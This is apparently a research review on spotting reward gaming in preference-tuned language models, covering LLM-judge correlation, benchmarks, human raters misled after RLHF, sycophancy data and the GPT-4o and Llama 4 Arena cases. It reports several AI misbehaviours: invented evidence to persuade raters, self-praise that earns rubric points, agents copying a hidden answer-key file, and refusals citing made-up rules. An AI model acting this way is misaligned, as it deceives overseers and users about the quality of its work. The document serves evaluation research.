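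Adding weaker judges can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. Using only the three models from different companies gave higher accuracy, 93.3 percent, but on a second dataset the expanded panel beat them by 71.3 to 68.0 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones and that the best single judge beat the panel.

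One reason automatic judges miss errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This makes weaker models look more accurate than they are. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models are correlated with those of models built specifically for grading.

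These correlations come from ordinary answers, so they don't measure how often a trick learned against one judge works on another. The success of Liu and colleagues' Llama model under GPT-4.1 shows that this can happen.

A second judge is still worth having because a fall in its score is informative, even if a rise is not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that if the second judge were only stricter than the training judge by a fixed amount, its score curve would be lower but have the same shape. So if its curve falls while the training judge's rises, a fixed bias cannot explain the difference, and gaming becomes a likely explanation.

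The instructions given to the second judge also matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. The training judge used a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Three frontier models then compared the tuned model with the baseline. They preferred the tuned model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the baseline on 78.4 percent without it.

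On a seven-point scale, the tuned model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90.2 percent of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. A better judge applying the same rubrics would not have revealed these losses. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out errors shared among their judges, so a human comparison would still be useful.

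Prompts on which the reward and a judge's score diverge are a sensible place for people to start reading. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tracked small models, about the size of GPT-2, with one judge model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In 3 of 12 settings, average scores showed no sign of gaming, but on some individual prompts the reward rose while the main judge's score fell. Even a one-point change on a ten-point scale counted, so some of these cases are noise.

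### Does agreement with people carry over?

Developers usually justify an automatic judge by its agreement with human raters on a sample of answers, but agreement can be much lower on a larger set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) adjusted the prompt of a judge that rates code quality until its scores exactly matched those of human experts on 80 percent of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the scores matched on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54 directories. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 percent.

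This judge's prompt had become too closely fitted to a small sample, though nobody had optimised any code to score well with the judge. Part of the drop may also come from the labels, because people had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the rest.

Optimising answers against a judge can also make its rare mistakes common. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of answer that makes up only one in 1,000 baseline answers. This lowers measured agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so hardly anyone would notice. Training then makes such answers more common because they score well, and eventually the mistake may affect most of the model's answers.

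In another of Wahi's projects, an automatic optimiser rewrote a document-review agent's prompt. The new prompt made the agent fill its explanations with words the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) preference-tuned models to summarise posts using a fixed GPT-4 judge and collected human ratings at ten checkpoints. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last. With a Llama-3-70B judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

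Gaming may not explain the whole decline, because tuned answers can also be harder to rank, as they probably were in the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. But Akter and colleagues also give an example of two answers whose scores differed much only when people rated them. The judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points and 8.1 to a clear, concise one, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9.

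High agreement did not predict a good result for Liu and colleagues either. Their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement). Giving the larger judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 0.90. Models tuned against the larger judge, with or without rubrics, still ended up scoring poorly with the gold judge.

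### What can MMLU and GSM8K scores rule out?

A preference-tuned model can keep its scores on fixed-answer benchmarks while its other answers get worse. Steady scores suggest that tuning has left the tested skills intact, but some papers also cite them as evidence that a model has not gamed its reward. Common choices are MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers.

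Benchmarks miss some faults partly because the scoring program checks only a letter or a number. A model can surround the correct letter with padding and self-praise and still earn the mark. A model that learned to refuse essay prompts may also still answer multiple-choice questions as before. The length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues also did damage that MMLU did not detect.

A model can also reach the correct final number on a GSM8K problem through invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues list this as one of the main forms of gaming, along with padding and exploiting format. A person who reads the working can spot errors that a program comparing only final numbers would miss.

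A benchmark close to the training task is more likely to reveal problems. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused gaming by adding a known bias to a judge, a fixed bonus on top of its normal score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They then tuned Qwen3-4B on instruction following and tested it on Arena-Hard, IFBench (following precise instructions) and WritingBench (writing tasks).

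| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself scored lowest on IFBench and highest on Arena-Hard. WritingBench scores were lower with all three bonuses. Differences of a point or two on Arena-Hard may be noise, but its scores clearly did not reflect the damage from self-praise. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features the models had learned to produce.

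### Which faults do people notice?

Most of the faults in these cases are obvious to someone reading the answers, and many are easy to count once somebody has described them. For example, *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that tuned models earned high rubric scores by claiming that their answers were correct. A keyword search flagged 3,082 such responses for a second grading. This time the judge was told about the trick and had to quote supporting text for each criterion, and the scores fell.

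| Fault | Documented example | Cheap automatic check | What the check cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answers | Refusals that cite an invented rule (Liu and colleagues) | Count refusals, duplicates and near-empty answers | Whether a refusal was justified |
| Padding | Text 40 percent longer with no added information (Akter and colleagues) | Compare length with the baseline's | Whether the extra text is useful |
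| Templated style | Headings in 59 percent of answers to HotpotQA questions (Su) | Count headings, bullet points and stock sections | Whether the format suits the question |
| Self-praise | Claims of correctness that earn rubric points (*OPD Before RL*) | Search for known phrases | Whether new wording does the same thing |
| Odd tone | Blessings at the end of health answers (Wang and colleagues) | Compare word frequencies with the baseline's | Whether the tone suits the occasion |

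A program can detect duplicates, stock sections and known phrases as well as a person can, and it can check every answer at every checkpoint. It does worse on padding: when Akter and colleagues tried to identify gaming from length alone, they reached an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

Their own method, which includes a test of how much the judge's score changes when only an answer's format changes, reached 0.73. About a quarter of the answers it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about a fifth of the cases people had identified. It is therefore useful for choosing which answers people should read, but it can't replace reading them.

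People are most useful for finding a fault that nobody has described yet, but there is less evidence on how reliably they do this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, five authors labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, but they were given a definition of the fault. This shows that people can recognise a fault they know about, but it doesn't show that raters would notice it unprompted.

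Some faults are also hard to see in a single answer. Neat headings look like good writing in one answer, but not when the same ones appear in fifty unrelated answers. Wang and colleagues compared automatic monitors on six runs in which they had caused gaming. Monitors that judged a few answers from each checkpoint separately missed it in three of the runs. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected it in all six. Human readers can likewise compare a batch of the tuned model's answers with the baseline's.

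The agent's success also means that people are no longer the only way to find new faults. But each of those runs had only one planted bias, and Wang and colleagues have not tested the agent on several at once.

Sometimes a reader cannot see the problem. Wahi describes agents that found a file of expected answers and copied from it, scoring 100 percent on 47 contract-analysis cases. In a sealed environment, the same system scored 68.1 percent. The copied answers looked fine, but one case had a faulty answer key that no honest analysis could match. Passing that case revealed the copying, and Wahi now plants impossible cases in test sets.

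Other faults are visible only to an expert. Wahi's code judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under load. A human expert gave it 1. The judge had praised the program's conventional style and naming, and a rater with little programming experience might well have done the same. Flattery is also difficult for human raters, because people may notice it and still like it, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed.

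## When are human raters fooled as well?

Human approval can rise without better answers if raters share a weakness with the automatic scorer.

Suppose raters mark each answer as right or wrong. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $f$ the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept. Their overall approval rate is

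$$a = cs + (1-c)f$$

The approval rate $a$ rises when the share of correct answers $c$ rises, as the developer wants, but it also rises when the false approval rate $f$ does. If half the answers are correct, a 20-point rise in $f$ adds 10 points to $a$ even if no answer has improved. The raters' verdicts give only $a$, so the developer can't use them to tell which of the two caused an increase.

### Approval without correctness

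Wen and colleagues separated the training score from human judgment and true quality, and measured how preference tuning changes the false approval rate. They used two tasks with ground truth. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit. In APPS, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem (34 on average).

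The team made two baselines by training 7-billion-parameter models to imitate good examples, then tuned them by reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they tried both a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For APPS, the reward was passing the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters' verdicts (0.63). For passing the full set of tests, it was only 0.49.

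People then judged both models' answers to 250 questions from each dataset. The 35 QuALITY raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 APPS raters were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. No rater knew which model had produced an answer, and raters earned more for correct verdicts. The team had already dismissed 10 of 45 candidates for QuALITY and 10 of 20 for APPS, including people who agreed blindly with the model.

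| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after tuning | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after tuning | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups. The false approval rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain their increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points.

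The QuALITY raters were unreliable even before the model was tuned, with an error rate only 7 to 9 points below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so they could only skim it or look up a few details. After the model was tuned with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50 percent.

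The error rate rose for 71 percent, 76 percent and 90 percent of raters in the three setups, so the result was not caused by a few gullible raters. Raters also tried at least as hard with the tuned model. The QuALITY raters used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

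The raters' comments suggest how the tuned models persuaded them. Both QuALITY models made up evidence, but the baseline's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The tuned model consistently defended one answer, using invented statistics or passages quoted out of context.

The tuned model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the tuned model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The baseline's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

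In another run, the team rewarded the models for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose far less than before. The effect therefore depended on the flawed reward, not just on reinforcement learning.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen's team presented the experiment as standard practice that unintentionally misled people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had wanted to build on the study, but when they reran its code, they found that the tuned QuALITY model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

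They traced this to missing text. Both QuALITY reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could learn what a convincing argument looks like but could not check one. The model being tuned received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, it judged 86 to 88 percent of them insufficient. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to argue convincingly.

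The problem was milder on APPS. About a third of the task descriptions were longer than the 384-token limit, and programs were also limited to 384 tokens. The limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, one of the things that misled the raters.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. In the repaired version, they gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

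Since Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they did another run in which they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, and they conclude that the reward hacking had already disappeared. However, they count only falls in true quality as reward hacking, and a score that rises without better answers is still reward gaming.

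The same run also undercuts their own claim that the missing text entirely explains the gaming in the original experiment. Reintroducing the fault did not reproduce the fall in accuracy, so the older model or the old prompts must have contributed to the original fall.

Limited computing resources restricted the work to one of the three setups, and the human study was not repeated. So nobody has measured how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers, which still make up 28 percent of its answers.

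Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never prompted or trained the models to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded them for it. In their view, whether a behaviour is intended is a matter of degree.

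It is reasonable to study a deliberately weak reward model, but the paper did not mention that its reward model lacked the text, and it contrasted its own methods with rewards designed to be hacked. The comparison with hurried raters is also loose, because a person with three minutes can look up a quotation and the reward model could not. In the earlier study that the team cited as precedent, judges also lacked the full story, but a tool identified for them which quotations were genuine.

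The human measurements remain valid despite the critique, because the faults were in the training, not in how people judged the answers. They show that tuning against a flawed score can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who have the source in front of them. They do not show how often this happens when the models get the information they need, and the 24-point increase is a poor guide to what developers should expect from a well-built system.

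The APPS result is more reliable, because most problem descriptions fitted within the limit and even the critics doubt that shortening explains most of the effect. However, the reward was based on only two easy tests, and a developer with a full set of tests would normally use them all.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is when hired raters give the approval.

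### Do raters favour agreement?

A reward model could learn human weaknesses, such as a preference for sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter the user when an honest answer would not.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. The statistical model was right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

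Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

However, agreement is often the right response, and a preference for it is harmful only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled both the validity of the user's claim and the agreeableness of each answer. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers chosen to reflect different values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable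 one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference also concerns claims that a model should agree with. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters leaned most strongly towards agreement when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

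Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the method of collecting judgments matters. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so the claim at issue is usually their own, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined being the user. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters' role. Another limitation is that the labels come from a language model, although it agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 test cases.

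Raters with no stake in a claim can still choose the wrong answer because they cannot tell which one is right. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each pair of answers, five crowdworkers chose between one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and one that argued for it. To make the misleading answers as persuasive as possible, the team used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers had no internet access and did not hold the misconception. They usually chose the correct answer, but less reliably on the harder topics.

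The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the misleading answer higher than a correction with reasons 45 percent of the time. Across all topics, it scored the misleading answer higher than a correction without reasons 95 percent of the time.

Optimising against such a reward model does not always increase sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to what the user wanted to hear and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N on another model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often and was less likely to change a factual answer to suit the user. The reward model had learned to reward truthfulness as well as agreement.

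### What do users reward in conversation?

Ratings of single answers may differ from the ratings people give after using an assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth was given no instructions. About 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

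When a simulated user kept disputing the versions' answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without instructions 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. Yet people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without instructions, which got about the same ratings as the sycophantic versions. A language model that graded the finished emails found no significant difference in quality.

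The participants did not see the factual test, so their ratings do not show that they forgave wrong answers. Agreement is easier to justify on content moderation and four-day weeks than on questions of fact. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report evidence that people dislike heavy flattery. They had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to divide an investment, with or without advice from a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported what the participant was already inclined to do. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and there was weaker evidence that fewer of them wanted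 to use it again.

Neither experiment found any benefit from adding sycophancy to a current model. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, the greater danger is that human evaluation will lead developers to discard real improvements. Making a model less sycophantic may lower its win rate, as the ratings of the accuracy-first version suggest.

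### Confident answers and long answers

People can miss mistakes in confident-sounding text even when they are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowdworkers looked for specific kinds of error, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

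The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in unsure answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more confident.

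Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment with the same kind of raters, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the raters scored these lower more than 97 percent of the time. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters also tended to report factual errors in the misplaced answers, although the facts in them were no worse. A bad first impression seems to make people see nonexistent errors, and a good one may make them overlook real ones.

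The raters preferred longer answers until repetition became noticeable. Extra length can add useful detail, so this preference is partly justified, and a human comparison can correct for length.

Llama 2, the one model in the study known to have been tuned with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. Hosking and colleagues regard this as only preliminary evidence that such tuning increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways. Both the models and the crowdworkers' experience with them date from 2023, and people who now use chatbots every day may be harder to impress.

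### A GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the button data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

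Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The company decided to trust the users and later called this the wrong decision.

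The A/B test was not an independent check. Along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, it measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users gave flattery a thumbs-up in training, they would probably do so in the test too. The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, rather than whether a user enjoyed an answer.

The timing of the feedback may also have mattered. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that is pleasant at first can be tiresome or harmful after a week. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong.

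OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and has not isolated the effect of the button data, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it comes from the company responsible. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let some volunteers try new models early, and to stop a launch over behavioural concerns even when the metrics are good.

### A Llama 4 variant tuned for Chatbot Arena

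In the same month, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental chat version, not the one people could download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers with many emojis.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers, and it changed its rules. When it tested the downloadable version, the model ranked around 32nd. Arena ranks are statistically fragile, but a gap of 30 places between two variants of one model is hard to attribute to chance. Without ground truth, the votes do not show how much of the gap came from style rather than substance.

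Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site gave large companies an advantage. They counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on it before Llama 4. Choosing the variant that voters like best is a form of best-of-N with the public as the scorer, so it favours anything that wins votes. The paper also found that training on Arena data improved a model's Arena-Hard score by up to 112 percent in relative terms.

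LMArena answered that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024 and that every developer could test models privately. It said that it lists only publicly available models, and that new votes after release correct for a lucky result in private testing. It also objected that the 112 percent figure comes from Arena-Hard, which uses an automatic judge and so doesn't directly measure human votes. It saw nothing wrong with developers building models that people prefer.

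New votes remove luck, but they come from the same kind of voters, so they cannot correct for a weakness those voters share. If a developer has selected a model for its appeal to Arena visitors, a high score from other Arena visitors is a fair measure of that appeal but weak evidence of anything else.

### What helps raters?

*Items with known answers* make it possible to measure how far raters are fooled. The developer mixes questions that have ground truth into the study and counts how often raters accept wrong answers. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the share of correct answers:

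$$c = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

The developer has to measure $s$ and $f$ separately for each model. Suppose half of the baseline's answers are correct, and raters accept 80 percent of correct answers ($s$) and 40 percent of wrong ones ($f$). Approval is then 60 percent. If tuning raises $f$ to 60 percent and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70 percent. Using the baseline's rates would give an estimate of 75 percent correct, when the true figure is still 50 percent. If raters accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, the formula divides by zero, and approval gives no information about correctness.

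The wrong answers used to test raters should come from the tuned model itself. Crude planted errors only test whether raters are paying attention, and Hosking and colleagues' raters passed such a check while missing factual mistakes. Screening raters in advance is not enough either, since Wen and colleagues did so and their raters were still fooled. To detect sycophancy, the study also needs prompts in which the user is wrong. These could come from the 3,298 test messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote, in which each claim is labelled for validity.

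This method works only for questions that have correct answers. A developer can measure the false approval rate on factual questions and assume that it is similar for advice or essays, but that assumption may be wrong.

More time should help where checking is slow. People without a time limit set the correct answers for QuALITY, while people with three minutes were barely better than chance on the same kind of question. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the people without a limit also worked in groups and weren't shown a model's arguments. Extra time is also of little use to raters who can't see the source text. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but they didn't have the full text of the story.

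*Sources and tools* help only if raters use them. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters still missed errors. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Since median pay came to more than £13 an hour, the typical pair took less than three minutes, which left little time to look things up. The APPS raters could run any test they liked but wrote only a handful of simple ones. In such cases, it is better to give raters the evidence directly, for example by showing them the results of a full set of tests or marking quotations that do not appear in the source. Marking quotations would have exposed those the tuned model invented, but not its selective use of genuine passages.

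A cheaper change is to ask raters about errors before asking for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first went through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. This makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it doesn't help them find errors that a confident tone conceals.

Model-written critiques point out possible mistakes for the rater to check. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that such critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. In a 2024 study of code, McAleese and colleagues found that people preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with it did so less often than the model alone.

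Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, has a mixed record on QuALITY. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who could not read the passage chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn debates did not help people.

Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assistance for human raters, apart from the one by Saunders, have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Their own results are a reason to insist on such tests. A detector that reads a model's internal activity spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their preference-tuned model.

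## How should the human comparison be set up?

A developer has to choose the prompts, the baseline, the question for the raters and the way to count their verdicts. Each choice makes some kinds of reward gaming easier to see and others harder. It is safest to make all four choices before anyone rates an answer, because a developer who has already seen the verdicts can often find a way of counting them that favours the new model.

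### Which prompts?

The prompts should be new to the tuned model. It may have learned answers that suit its training prompts, so a win on those is weak evidence that it would win on others. If the study will also compare the automatic judge with people, the prompts should be new to the judge too. Wahi's code judge matched experts much better on the 15 directories used to adjust its prompt than on the full set, so a human study on those 15 would have made it look reliable.

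Choosing between checkpoints also requires its own prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 posts for choosing models during development and left them out of their reported evaluations.

Overlap between public prompt collections is easy to miss. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tuned several language models on about 13,000 prompts and tested them on five benchmarks. Before training, they removed every training prompt that matched a benchmark prompt exactly, or that shared with one both sequences of words and a specific detail such as a title or a name. They found 27 such prompts, all from a single collection of writing prompts.

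The win rate depends on the mix of prompts. About two thirds of the posts that Stiennon and colleagues used were about relationships, so a fault that appeared only in summaries of posts about personal finance would hardly have changed the win rate. Some prompts should have known answers so the developer can measure the false approval rate. If people rate several checkpoints, every checkpoint should answer the same prompts.

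A random sample of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the overall win rate, but it may contain few examples of a fault that affects only some prompts. The developer can find such faults sooner by oversampling prompts on which the tuned model's proxy score is unusually high, since those include the answers that the scorer overrates most. The overall win rate is then a weighted average,

$$W = \sum_h \pi_h w_h$$

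where $\pi_h$ is the share of all prompts that belong to group $h$, and $w_h$ is the win rate among the rated prompts from that group.

Suppose the proxy score is unusually high on 10 percent of prompts because the model has learned a trick. Raters prefer the tuned model on 30 percent of those prompts and on 60 percent of the rest, so its true win rate is 57 percent. A random sample of 400 prompts would include about 40 with the trick. If the developer instead takes 200 prompts from each group, raters see five times as many prompts with the trick. The raw win rate is then 45 percent, which makes the tuned model look worse than the original, but weighting the groups at 10 and 90 percent brings the estimate back to 57 percent. This estimate is less precise than one from the random sample, with a standard error of about 3.1 points instead of 2.5.

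Raters also need to see ordinary prompts, because oversampling by proxy score does not help detect a fault that raises the score a little on every prompt, such as slightly more padding in each answer.

### Which baseline?

The natural baseline for a tuned model is the model it started from, because the two differ only in the tuning. A win rate below 50 percent means raters think tuning made the answers worse. A comparison with a rival model cannot show this. If the developer tuned both models against the same reward model, both may have learned the same way of gaming the reward, and raters will then see it in both answers of every pair.

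A fixed set of answers written by people lets a developer compare many models on one scale, but if those answers are poor, a model can have a high win rate without being good. Stiennon and colleagues found weak references in a dataset of news articles. Their raters gave an article's first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the dataset's reference summary. The team examined 20 cases with a large gap. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

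Comparing the tuned model with one tuned by another method serves a different purpose, which is to find out which method is better. For a fair comparison, neither model should be optimised more strongly than the other. One way to ensure this is to choose versions with the same KL divergence from the starting model. This works only if the methods are similar enough for their KL divergences to be comparable, and best-of-N and reinforcement learning are not.

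Models at equal KL divergence can still give answers of different lengths. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters using ordinary DPO and, separately, a version of DPO that estimates annotators' liking for long answers separately from quality. Both tuned models reached a KL divergence of 0.033 per token, but the DPO model's answers averaged 385 tokens and the other's 341, compared with 289 for the starting model. If raters like long answers, a comparison at equal KL divergence would still favour DPO. A second comparison at equal length would show how much the difference in length affected the ratings.

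Both models should generate their answers under the same settings. Stiennon and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero for every model in their final evaluations, which removes most of the randomness from word choice. For reasoning models, the reasoning text should also be removed before scoring, as Weng and colleagues did, so that only the part a user would read counts.

### One preference or several ratings?

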